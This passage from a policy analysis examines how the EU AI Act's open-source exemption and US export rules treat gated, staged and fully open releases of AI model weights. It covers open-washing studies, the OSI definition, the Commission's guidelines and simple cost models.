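Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, concludes from a legal analysis that the Act discourages people from contributing to and maintaining open-source projects based in Europe, despite its exemptions. She finds the exemptions very limited. She also criticises the exemption for open-source AI systems, which is separate from the one for general-purpose models, because it does not define those systems precisely. If developers cannot tell whether they qualify, the exemption gives them little reason to change a release.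 Kazeeva also warns that the vague wording encourages "openish" systems, which suggests that some developers might keep a restriction and still claim the exemption.

Her analysis gives reason to doubt that Europe's rules, taken together, make open release attractive. But it does not rule out the penalty on gated releases, because a university could find the Act discouraging as a whole and still save money by removing a download form.

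### Universities, non-profits and small companies

The commercial explanation works best for companies with chips, cloud services or advertising to sell. Lambert writes in *Interconnects* that very few businesses have "a real monetary reason" to build open models, and he describes most such work in 2025 as a matter of hope, principle or generosity. If he is right, business interests explain fewer open releases than the sceptics suppose, and developers without those interests may be more sensitive to cost.

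Documentation costs depend little on a developer's income. If documenting a model costs €20,000, that would take 10% of a laboratory's €200,000 grant but only 0.01% of a company's €200 million budget. The company can also reuse the work for its next model. Castro similarly expects a company that develops an open model by itself to face the same compliance burden as the maker of a proprietary one, but thinks the rules' complexity may deter projects that rely on scattered contributors with no company behind them. His view is plausible, but he offers no figures.

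A small developer is not necessarily likely to remove a gate on its models. Many non-profits never wanted one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model and released its weights, data and training code. Other developers value a restriction too much to give it up. The report also describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence meant to keep the recordings with the communities that provided them. Less paperwork would be a a poor reason to break that promise, and a speech model may not count as a general-purpose model anyway.

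The saving may also be smaller than it looks. Osborne notes that open-source developers already commonly publish model cards, short documents describing a model and its limits. The Act's research exemption may remove the cost for some universities whether or not they restrict access.

The exemption is therefore most likely to matter to a small developer that has a general-purpose model below the systemic-risk threshold, cannot rely on the research exemption, and only slightly prefers a gated release. The sceptics' evidence from Alibaba, Meta and Nvidia cannot show how such a developer would behave.

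The sceptical view would be wrong about large companies if they gave up commercially useful restrictions to qualify for an exemption. The EU rules offer a way to check, because the duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025 and systemic-risk models cannot get the exemption. Suppose that after that date the same companies removed forms and usage limits from their smaller models but kept them on their systemic-risk models. The larger models' greater value could explain why they had more restrictions to begin with, but it could not easily explain why the companies lifted restrictions on the smaller ones just as the exemption began to save money.

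## The case for rewarding only full openness

A strict test, which exempts only models that anyone can download, use, change and share, could still be the right policy even if the exemption leads some developers to drop a gate. Its supporters argue that developers should earn relief from disclosure duties by disclosing information to the public, and that a looser test would reward false claims of openness. They also argue that gates give companies power over researchers and rivals, and that a clear line is easy for regulators to apply.

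### Relief in exchange for disclosure

EU lawmakers lifted documentation duties for open models partly because they regarded these models as already transparent. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes them as "providing transparency through their open nature". A gated model offers no such substitute for documentation, because people whom the developer turns away cannot examine it. They have to rely on regulators, who need the documentation to do their job.

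This argument assumes that an open release reveals roughly what the documentation would, but often it does not. The documentation for regulators covers the training process, the data, the computing resources and the energy used, and weights reveal little about these. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their flagship models, and the average was about 41 out of 100. Two companies with open flagship models, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged only 30. Supporters of a strict test can reply that the law should tighten the exemption to demand more disclosure from open developers, not extend it to gated models.

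A gated developer can also publish full technical documentation for everyone while checking who downloads the weights. A strict test would deny it the exemption, but it would lose little, because it would already have done most of the work the exemption would spare it. The developers with the most to lose want to restrict their models and also avoid documenting them, and it is hard to see why the law should help them do that. Some developers that disclose a great deal would still face extra work. A university that explains its model in a research paper may have to rewrite the material for regulators, and a developer outside the EU would have to appoint a representative there.

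### How researchers have measured open-washing

Open-washing means presenting a product as open, to gain goodwill or lighter regulation, while withholding much of what people need to study or rebuild it. *Towards meaningful open AI* (Liesenfeld, 2024) treats it mainly as a marketing practice and calls it widespread.

That conclusion comes from a survey of 40 text generators and six image generators whose developers described them as open. In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) judged each system on 14 features, including its training data, code, weights, documentation and licence. A feature earned one point if open, half a point if partly open and nothing if closed. A few text generators, such as OLMo Instruct and BloomZ, came close to full openness. Roughly the bottom third offered little beyond their weights, and the models from Meta, Google, Microsoft,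 Cohere and Mistral all ranked low. Meta, for example, described the training data for Llama 2 only as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources".

Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) later expanded this work into the European Open Source AI Index, which assesses models on 15 features. By August 2026 it listed more than 120 text models. YuLan-Mini, from a Chinese university, and Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, ranked highest, while well-known open-weight models such as Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and Qwen were in the lower half. Lumo, an assistant from the privacy company Proton, came last. Dingemanse (2025) notes that Proton advertised Lumo's code as fully open source but left readers to guess which language models it used.

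Other studies find that developers are most secretive about training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that, among the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, those with publicly available training data received 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025. *MusGO* (2025) applied a similar framework to 16 music generators and found that only one, Stable Audio Open, had fully open training data.

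The rankings depend on what researchers count. IBM scored 95 in Wan and colleagues' index, the highest score in that index's history, but its Granite model is in the lower half of the European index. The first index measures how much a company discloses about its practices, while the second also covers whether it releases the components.

These studies show that many developers call their models open while disclosing little, but not that developers falsely claim the legal exemption. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse published their survey more than a year before the EU's duties on general-purpose models began to apply, and a blog post that calls a model "open source" is not a legal claim. In *Why Europe needs the OSAID*, Maris asserts that companies exploited the AI Act's imprecise exemption for open-washing. Maris works for the Open Source Initiative, which campaigns for a stricter definition. Companies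 would probably stretch a loose legal test too, but nobody has measured how often they do.

The surveys also give little reason to focus on gates. Most of the points that models miss are for data, code and documentation, which a developer can withhold just as easily when anyone can download the weights. A strict rule against gates would not address this kind of open-washing.

### The Open Source Initiative's definition

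The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Under its Open Source AI Definition, people must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. The developer must provide three things:

- the weights and other parameters;
- the complete source code for training and running the system;
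- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The developer doesn't have to release the data itself. A hospital could describe the patient records it used without publishing them, for instance.

The OSI definition is stricter than the EU test on data and code. The EU test does not require the training code. It requires a summary of the training content, but every provider of a general-purpose model must publish that anyway. inno3's *Open Source and AI* therefore calls the EU definition minimalist and warns that it guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical way to replicate the model. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025) list Pythia and OLMo as examples of models that meet the OSI definition, and Llama, Mixtral and Granite as models that fail it. Mixtral fails even though it has a standard open-source licence,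 the kind the EU exemption requires.

The OSI is also stricter than the Commission about restrictions. Its phrase "without having to ask for permission" leaves very little room for gated access, although an identity check that anyone can pass is arguably not a request for permission. The Commission accepts some checks and limits on use if they serve safety. The EU is stricter about money, because it withholds the exemption from models that developers monetise, while the OSI definition has no rule against charging.

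Some people think even the Open Source Initiative (OSI) asks for too little openness. In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers adopted a non-binding set of labels for AI openness. To use the label "Open Source AI", a developer may withhold training data only if sharing it is legally or technically impossible. The OSI (2026), which helped draft the document, acknowledges that this exception is narrower than its own.

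Many users care much less about training data. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running open models. Its members often said they could not afford to retrain a large model, so access to the full training process would be of little practical use to them. This suggests that a model can be very useful to the public without meeting the OSI definition, though a regulator or an academic may still need the training data to look for copyright violations or bias.

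### Who may study a model or compete with its maker

A developer who controls access to a model can refuse people who might criticise it or build a better one. In April 2025, 31 members of the European Parliament complained to the Commission that Meta banned the use of Llama to train other AI systems and made the most successful businesses built on Llama negotiate a special licence. They wrote in *Mislabelling of Open Source AI* (2025), a letter on the Open Source Initiative's website, that such AI is "only free and open until a business wants to compete with them". They asked the Commission to confirm that models with these restrictions do not count as open source under the Act.

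Researchers have a similar complaint. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which presents a small language model with a fully auditable training process, argues that a few companies harm open research by limiting access and then shift responsibility to users. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse note that many research teams based studies on OpenAI's hosted davinci models, which the company later withdrew, making the results difficult to reproduce. Downloadable weights would have avoided this problem, even if only approved researchers could get them.

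Public access can also lead to findings that a company would rather avoid. Outsiders audited LAION, the open image dataset behind Stable Diffusion, and found pornography, misogyny and harmful stereotypes. A company that chose its own auditors would have little reason to pick the people most likely to publish such results. This is good evidence for public scrutiny, but the auditors needed the data more than the weights. A developer could publish its data and still check who downloads the model.

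A strict exemption also does little to reduce a company's power over access. A company that profits from excluding rivals will probably pay for the documentation and keep its restrictions, as the size of Moonshot's licence fees suggests. The strict test only denies that company regulatory relief. Small developers are more likely to drop a gate, but critics worry far less about them than about Meta.

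### The value of a clear line

Regulators can check a licence against a list in minutes. To decide whether restricting access is justified, they would need to know how dangerous the model is, whom the developer rejects and whether a less restrictive precaution would work. A clear rule also helps developers, since a small laboratory can tell whether it qualifies without hiring a lawyer.

The OSI has defended such a line for open-source software for decades. In the OSI forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, one contributor recalls that Microsoft and others promoted partly open licences in the early 2000s because the "open source" label was so valuable, and thinks the AI Act makes the label even more tempting. If the law recognised degrees of openness, every company would have an incentive to argue that its restrictions were minor.

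Liesenfeld and Dingemanse see the same danger but reach nearly the opposite conclusion, and would score many features separately. They argue that if everything depends on the licence, a company can put an approved licence on its weights, disclose nothing else and collect the benefits, and lobbyists have only one definition to weaken. Separate scores make the result harder to manipulate, but regulators have more to check and more choices to make about how to weight each feature.

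Even a licence test needs more checking than it seems to. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,077 models on Hugging Face labelled with common permissive licences. Of these, 95.8% lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Without them, it may be unclear whether users have the rights that the named licence would grant. Much of this is probably carelessness, and a developer can fix it by adding a file. Still, a regulator who relied on labels would exempt many models with incomplete licences, while requiring complete paperwork would rule out nearly all the models in the sample.

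The OSI definition would best prevent open-washing, but it is harder still to apply, because someone must judge whether the data information is "sufficiently detailed". Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* concludes that the definition needs a compliance process for individual systems as well as for licences. RedMonk, a software industry analyst firm, reports that few have adopted the definition and argues that the openness of AI, unlike that of source code, should be judged on a spectrum.

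### Safety gates and commercial restrictions

The main objection to the strict view is that it treats very different restrictions alike. A laboratory that checks identities to keep out criminals fails the test, as does a company that bans its competitors. In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue that a choice between "open" and "closed" hides such differences, and that policymakers should assess the openness of data, code, weights and other components separately.

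BloomZ was among the most transparent models in Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's survey, but its developers released the weights under a licence that forbids some harmful uses, which conflicts with the OSI's requirement to allow use for any purpose. A model with an unrestricted licence and undisclosed training data could do better under a test based on restrictions alone, although the public would know much less about it. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse describe licences like BloomZ's as an extra layer of safety and accountability, and do not count them as open-washing.

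Regulators can often tell from a restriction's terms whether it serves a commercial purpose, even if, as supporters of a strict test can argue, they cannot know a company's motives. A ban on training competing models, a required share of revenue and a special licence for businesses with many users all protect the developer's income, and a developer concerned only with misuse needs none of them. An identity check does not keep out competitors if everyone who passes it gets access. Lawmakers could list the acceptable restrictions, and regulators could apply that list nearly as easily as a list of licences.

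The reply also depends on which duty the exemption removes. The Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules* reports that the first draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models contained requirements that open-source projects could not meet. For example, a developer who lets anyone use a model for any purpose cannot also enforce an acceptable-use policy, while one who approves each user can at least try. It makes sense to exempt only the first developer from such a duty. But both can write technical documentation, so impossibility is no reason to treat them differently when the duty is to document the model.

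The reply is weakest for gates that depend on the developer's judgment, as many researcher-only tiers do. If a company decides case by case who counts as a legitimate researcher, it can reject a critic and cite safety, and a regulator could detect this only by reviewing individual decisions. A list of acceptable restrictions could require the company to publish its criteria and explain each refusal, but someone would still have to hear appeals.

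## What the EU exemption is worth and which gates forfeit it

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) already come close to listing the checks and licence terms a developer can add to an open model without losing the AI Act's exemption. They allow more than the Act's wording suggests, including identity checks. But everyone who passes the check must be free to give the model to others, which removes much of the reason for having a gate.

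The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They still matter a great deal, because only the Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models, and it has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### The duties that the exemption removes

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) of the Act free an eligible developer from three duties:

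- writing technical documentation, keeping it up to date and giving it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- preparing separate documentation for "downstream providers", the companies that build the model into their own products;
- appointing an authorised representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere.

The developer must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting copyright holders' opt-outs from data mining, and must publish a summary of the content it used for training. These duties remain because, according to Recital 104 of the Act, a developer can publish a model's weights without revealing much about the training data or how it dealt with copyright.

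The exemption saves less work than the list suggests, because an eligible developer must still publish how the model is built, what kinds of input and output it handles, what it can and cannot do, and what someone needs in order to integrate it into a product. The documentation for downstream providers, as the European Commission describes it, contains much of the same information, plus the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, and the origin and selection of the training data. The main saving is therefore the file for regulators, and some items in that file are easier to produce than they sound. For instance, a developer that never measured its energy use can estimate it from the computing power it used, according to the Commission's answers to common questions about the Act.

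If this paperwork takes an engineer and a lawyer two weeks each, at €1,000 a day, it would cost €20,000, far less than the €400,000 estimate for the Act in general. The cost recurs because the developer must update the documentation for as long as the model is in use.

An American non-profit has slightly more to gain by dropping a disqualifying gate than a Dutch university with the same model, because the non-profit would also save the cost of a representative.

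The exemption also reduces legal risk. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. The limit is the higher of the two, so the €15 million figure applies to any developer with a turnover below €500 million. An exempt developer can still be fined over its copyright policy or training summary, but not over the documentation duties from which it is exempt.

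### Models that are too small, too narrow or too large

The exemption matters only for models within a roughly hundredfold range of training compute. The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, and the exemption no longer applies.

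Below 10^23 operations, a developer usually has none of these duties, so it can gate a model without losing anything. The Commission revised its first proposed threshold because several of its examples were research models from universities and non-profits, which it did not consider typical of what the Act should cover. Many academic models are therefore outside the rules.

Narrow models are outside them too, whatever their size. The Commission's examples include models trained with 10^24 operations, but only to transcribe speech, play chess or predict the weather. A model that could only design proteins would presumably also be outside them, although a cautious laboratory might want to restrict it.

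People who modify someone else's model also have few duties. They take on the duties of a general-purpose model's provider only if the change is significant. The Commission's rough threshold is more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and most fine-tuning takes far less. A hospital could adapt an open model to its own field, share the new weights only with vetted researchers and owe none of the duties that the exemption removes.

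These limits considerably narrow the case that exemptions penalise staged and gated releases, at least in Europe. The university laboratory most likely to drop a gate to avoid paperwork would face that paperwork only if it trained a fairly large and versatile model from scratch, which few universities can afford to do.

### Which restrictions the Commission accepts

The table applies the European Commission's reading of the exemption's conditions to common restrictions on models that are otherwise eligible.

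| Restriction | Does the developer keep the exemption? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check for security | Yes, if it does not discriminate unfairly | The Commission accepts reasonable safety and security measures |
| Form that collects personal data for marketing | No | The Commission treats this as a form of payment |
| Ban on specific dangerous uses | Yes, if it is proportionate and objective | The Commission accepts limits that prevent significant risks |
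| Approval for researchers only | Probably not | Anyone interested should be able to obtain the model |
| Research-only or non-commercial licence | No | Users must be free to use the model for other purposes |
| Ban on redistribution | No | Users must be free to pass the model on |
| Extra licence above a certain number of users | No | The developer is restricting use by scale |
| Free academic use but paid commercial use | No | The developer is charging for use |
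| Access only through the developer's servers | No, even if access is free | The weights are not public |
| Optional paid support alongside public weights | Yes | Nobody has to buy it to use the model |

A developer who adds an identity check to an otherwise open model, as in the example that opened the case against exemptions, would therefore keep the EU exemption as long as the check does not discriminate unfairly. The Commission's example of unfair discrimination is rejecting people because of their country of origin.

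The exemption also depends on how the developer uses the information it collects. Recital 103 denies the exemption to developers who use personal data for purposes other than improving security, compatibility or interoperability. The Commission is stricter, mentioning only security and excluding commercial or financial gain. A developer could probably keep a list of downloaders to warn them about a dangerous fault. It could lose the exemption if it used the same list to advertise or to show investors how many companies had downloaded the model. Ordinary download forms that ask for an employer and an email address for no stated reason are therefore riskier than a stricter check with a clear security purpose.

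A research-only licence clearly forfeits the exemption, but the guidelines give no example of a gate that admits only researchers and then lets them use the model for anything. Since the Commission understands access as a right of "anyone interested", turning applicants away for lacking a university post would probably forfeit the exemption too. A developer that rejected only applicants with a record of serious cybercrime would have a better argument, because the refusal would concern security. How much judgement a developer can exercise between these cases is unsettled.

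Limits on use raise a similar problem. The Commission says a licence should allow use with no restrictions except those on attribution and the terms of redistribution. A few paragraphs later, it accepts specific, safety-oriented terms restricting uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The later paragraph is more specific, so developers can probably rely on it. A ban on using the model to develop biological weapons should be allowed. A ban on "unethical" use might be too vague, and a ban on all use by armed forces might unfairly target a category of users.

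Commercial developers can also keep the exemption while selling support, extra tools or a premium version, provided that the open model works without them. Microenterprises, the EU's smallest class of business, can charge each other for a model without losing the exemption. But a company cannot qualify if it offers a model only on its own website and charges for access or shows advertisements there.

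### How the right to redistribute weakens an identity check

Under the European Commission's reading, if a developer checks the identity of everyone who downloads its model from its website, the first person to pass must be allowed to post the model on another website with no checks.

The chance that a model stays behind its gate falls quickly as more people obtain it. If each of n recipients has a probability p of posting a copy, and they decide independently, the chance that none of them does is:

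(1 − p)^n

If each of 200 recipients has a 1% probability of redistributing the model, the chance that none of them does is about 13%. A ban on redistribution would not stop everyone, but if it reduced each recipient's probability to 0.1%, the chance would rise to about 82%. These figures are invented, but a popular model would have far more than 200 users, so a gate without such a ban would probably not last long.

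A developer can try to attach conditions to the copies. Under *Recital 102*, a licence still counts as free and open-source if it requires people to pass the model on under identical or comparable terms, so a ban on dangerous uses could apply to each later user. But the Commission says conditions on redistribution often amount only to crediting the author and keeping the copyright notice. Requiring anyone who passes the model on to repeat the identity check would go well beyond that, and nothing in the guidelines suggests that the Commission would accept it.

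An identity check may still delay wider distribution, but developers who use gates usually want to keep the weights among the people they have approved. In the EU, they must give up the exemption to do that. The notch is therefore at the ban on redistribution, a little further from full openness than it would be if every gate forfeited the exemption.

### Systemic-risk models and staged release

Developers of systemic-risk models cannot reduce their documentation duties by removing a gate. The category includes models that the Commission designates because their capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, even if training took fewer than 10^25 operations. Calls for staged release mostly concern systemic-risk models, since these are the most likely to have undiscovered dangerous abilities. The exemption therefore does not reward full openness for the models where staging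 would probably do the most good.

For these models, staged releases and gates can help developers meet their legal duties. Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life, and the European Commission mentions thorough assessments before key decisions as one way to do so. In a staged release, the developer can make each wider release depend on a new assessment. A gate can also count as a measure to reduce risk. But it cannot take a model out of the systemic-risk category, because the Commission judges whether a model poses a systemic risk without considering the precautions around it.

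Further training can also move a published model into the systemic-risk category. The Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large initial training run as the same model, and it adds up the computing power. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, publishes the weights and later trains it with another 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the developer loses the exemption and must also start managing systemic risks. If it had gated access to the weights, it would at least know who had the earlier version.

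### An example: three months for researchers, then open release

Suppose a European developer trains a language model with 10^24 operations. On 1 February 2027 it gives the weights to 40 approved researchers in the EU, who agree to use them only for research and not to pass them on. On 1 May it publishes the model under a free and open-source licence. The exemption clearly covers the May release. Whether the developer has any duties before then depends on whether it has "placed the model on the market".

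The Act defines placing a model on the market as first supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission confirms that a free open-source release can qualify. Its guidelines give examples that include uploading a model to a public repository, offering access through an API and installing a copy on a customer's own computers. None of the examples in the guidelines involves a small group of researchers testing a model.

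| Duty | February to April, if the trial places the model on the market | February to April, if it does not | From 1 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | No |
| Documentation for downstream providers | Yes | No | No |
| EU representative, for a developer based elsewhere | Yes | No | No |
| Copyright policy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Summary of training content | Yes | No | Yes |

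If the developer is a company that hopes to profit from the model, the trial looks like part of a commercial activity even though the researchers pay nothing. If the developer is a university sharing work with colleagues elsewhere, the trial is probably not commercial, though that could change if a company funds the university and receives early access. Non-profits are harder to classify because, under EU product law, a non-profit can act commercially, depending on the facts of each case.

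A university that does nothing commercial may have no duties after 1 May either. The exemption would then not reduce its duties, so it would have no legal reason to skip the trial.

Developers might also rely on the Act's research exclusions. Article 2(6) excludes models put into service solely for scientific research, but it fits the example poorly because the developer plans to let businesses use the model three months later. The argument would be stronger if the developer intended to keep the model for researchers permanently, though it would still be uncertain because the Act defines "putting into service" for AI systems and not for models.

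Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the AI Act until the model is placed on the market. This seems intended to cover trials that look for faults before release. But the exclusion would not apply if giving the weights to 40 outsiders already counts as placing the model on the market. It also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so giving the model to researchers who look for weaknesses in a laboratory is legally safer than giving it to doctors who try it on patients. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) concludes that, despite its exclusions, the Act in many cases does not account for how AI researchers work.

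If the trial does place the model on the market, the exemption does not apply from February to April, because the licence for those months forbids redistribution and commercial use. The open release in May probably does not excuse the missing documentation retroactively. Article 53(2) covers models that "are released" under a free and open-source licence, which most naturally means from the day of that release. The developer could argue that the Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its life and should therefore judge the release plan as a whole. That argument is weak, because the same principle also suggests that the model was already on the market in February. The Commission's guidelines do not address whether a later open release can excuse earlier missing documentation.

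A company has several ways to reduce the risk of having to do this paperwork for a three-month trial. It could hire the researchers as testers, so that their work looks more like part of its own development. It could replace the research agreement with an identity check and an open licence, and accept that copies may spread. It could also run the trial only with researchers outside the EU. That would not supply the EU market at all, but European researchers would see the model last.

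Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The European Commission notes that this extra time may still apply to a new release today, because later versions from the same initial training run count as the same model. If the model in the example were a new version of one from 2024, the trial would end before the deadline.

Keeping a model in-house does not always avoid the duties either. The Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that models they never release are outside the Act. A developer that drops a researcher tier and uses the model only to run its own services may still have to write the documentation.

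### Enforcement since August 2026 and the Digital Omnibus

For the first year, the Commission could not punish developers who ignored these duties. On 2 August 2026, it gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, require changes, recall models from the market and impose fines. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models started with only 36 people.

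The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office now expects developers to have drafted their documentation and appointed a representative. Mätzler's firm acts as a representative for such developers, so it has first-hand knowledge of the requests and a commercial interest in developers taking them seriously. The duties the exemption removes are among the first the AI Office has asked about, so the exemption is now worth more than it was during the first year.

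The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed and simplified several parts of the AI Act but left the exemption unchanged. It did not amend Articles 2(6), 2(8), 53(2) or 54(6), and it did not reduce documentation costs for small developers of general-purpose models. It let more companies use a simplified documentation form, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring.

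The Omnibus treats openness differently in one new rule, a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. A developer whose system could foreseeably be misused in this way must have reasonable safeguards and respond when people get around them. According to the recital explaining the ban, a reasonable response depends partly on how the developer released the system, for example as open source. A developer who runs the system on its own website may therefore have to do more about reports of misuse than one who has published the weights. This approach has no notch, because what each developer must do depends on how much control it has.

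### What a doubtful gate costs

A developer with a gate in one of the unsettled categories has three choices. It can remove the gate, write the documentation anyway, or claim the exemption and risk a dispute. Let C again be the cost of the lifted duties, q the probability that the AI Office rejects the claim, and F the cost of the dispute, including legal fees and any fine. If the developer keeps the gate and takes the cheaper of the other two choices, the gate costs it:

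min(C, q(C + F))

Suppose C is €20,000 and F is €100,000. If the developer thinks there is a 5% chance of rejection, claiming the exemption has an expected cost of €6,000. At 20% the expected cost is €24,000, so it would be cheaper to write the documentation for €20,000. The developer would then pay the same amount whether its gate clearly fails or the Commission might well have accepted it. A cautious university might remove the gate instead.

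The AI Office's approach so far should keep F fairly low. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fall short. If a rejected claim led only to a conversation and €10,000 in legal fees, the expected cost at a 20% chance of rejection would fall back to €6,000. The Commission could also reduce q. It has promised to review its guidelines when experience makes that necessary, and adding a worked example of a researcher-only trial would settle much of the doubt.

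## US export law: publishing ends the control, selective sharing does not

A developer who gates a model in the EU may have to write some extra documentation. In the United States, a developer may need a government licence, which officials can refuse, to share a controlled technology with chosen foreigners, but needs no licence to publish it to the whole world. This rule is older than modern AI. The US government has tried twice to bring AI models under export controls, through a general rule in January 2025 and an order to one company in June 2026.

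### What counts as published

The Export Administration Regulations determine which civilian goods, software and technical information need a licence to leave the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the system, also treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. A California company that shows a controlled design to a French engineer on a work visa has therefore exported it to France.

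Unclassified technology and software generally fall outside US export regulations once they are published, which eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines as made "available to the public without restrictions upon [their] further dissemination". Someone can publish material by placing it in a public library, handing it out at an open conference, selling subscriptions to anyone who wants one, or posting it on a public website.

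The Code of Federal Regulations (2010), an older edition of the rules, gave the example of a scientist who wants to send a paper on a controlled subject to a foreign journal. The scientist needed no licence, because the regulations did not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". The answer was different if an employer or sponsor had restricted publication. Posting something online for the first time is a similar case, because it publishes the material and sends it abroad at the same time.

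The regulation does not mention model weights. The right-hand column below applies the regulation's wording to restrictions a developer might place on weights, next to the European Commission's reading of the EU exemption.

| Restriction | EU exemption | US exclusion for published technology |
|---|---|---|
| Fee that anyone may pay | Lost | Probably kept, since open subscriptions count as publishing |
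| Identity check for security | Kept, if it does not discriminate unfairly | Uncertain, and weaker if the developer turns people away |
| Ban on specific dangerous uses | Kept, if proportionate | Probably kept, since the test concerns dissemination and not use |
| Approval for researchers only | Probably lost | Lost |
| Ban on redistribution | Lost | Lost |
| Access only through the developer's servers | Lost | Probably lost, since the public never receives the weights |

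The US test is more lenient toward developers who charge and possibly stricter toward those who check identities. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)* gives a website with "no access controls" as an example of public material. A developer who took that as the standard would remove even a sign-up form. In both systems, a developer who bans redistribution loses the benefit.

Publishing does not end every control. Some encryption software remains subject to the regulations after publication, and so do files that a computer-controlled machine can use directly to make a gun. Commerce could try to write a similar exception for the weights of dangerous models, but developers would probably challenge it as a restriction on speech.

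### One model and two developers

Suppose two American companies have trained identical models, and the Commerce Department requires a licence to send the weights to any foreign person. Company A posts the weights on a public website and lets anyone copy them. Company B worries about misuse, so it wants to send them only to twenty vetted foreign laboratories that promise not to pass them on.

Company A needs no licence to publish, even though its downloaders may include the foreign militaries the control was meant to stop. Company B needs permission for all twenty laboratories and may have to wait for it. It must also ask who works at each one, because a British laboratory that shows the weights to a colleague from a third country may be making a deemed re-export. Both companies need licences for their own foreign employees until they publish the weights, so Company B needs them for as long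 as it keeps access gated.

The cost C in the argument about notches now includes legal fees, delay and the chance of a refusal. Suppose, using invented figures, that Company B values open release at $350,000 and gated release at $500,000, and that it would need twenty licences at $10,000 each. Gating is worth $150,000 more to Company B than publishing, but the licences would cost $200,000, so publishing is the better choice. A refusal could make the real cost much higher, because the gated release would then be illegal.

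Company B could also keep the gate and admit only US citizens and permanent residents, an option that the EU rules do not create. If D is the value of this domestic gate, the company compares O, G − C and D. With D at $400,000, it would choose the domestic gate over publishing ($350,000) and licensing the foreign laboratories ($300,000). Export law may therefore make some gates narrower without removing them. Foreign safety testers would lose most. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic said that the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards on its newest public model before release.

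A company that plans to publish later may be in a better position than one that plans to restrict access permanently. Under the eCFR text, publishing also includes submitting a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or "some other representation of knowledge" to researchers who do fundamental research, if the sender intends it to become public once accepted for publication. A developer could argue that this covers a three-month trial with academics before an open release. But the wording fits journal articles much better than model weights, which can be published without anyone's acceptance, so relying on it would be risky.

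This example assumes a licence requirement that most models do not face. The regulations allow much technology to be sent to most countries without a licence, and the Commerce Department no longer enforces a general control on model weights. An American university can usually send an ordinary model to a colleague in Germany if no sanctions or bans on particular recipients and uses apply. For most developers, then, selective sharing carries only the risk of a future licence requirement, which Commerce can impose with a single letter.

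### The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025

The US first attempted a general export control on model weights in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any recipient in any country. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

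The Bureau was mainly concerned about theft or diversion, and saw some risk even when the recipient was a vetted organisation in an allied country with good export controls. Officials were to judge each application by the sensitivity of the destination, the model's performance and the security measures the recipient had agreed to. The rule also made exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies, partly because American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well.

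The control did not apply to published weights, however powerful the model. The Bureau judged that the economic and social benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, reasoning that nobody would bother to divert them when a stronger model was free to download. Each advance in the best open-weight model would therefore have exempted more closed models.

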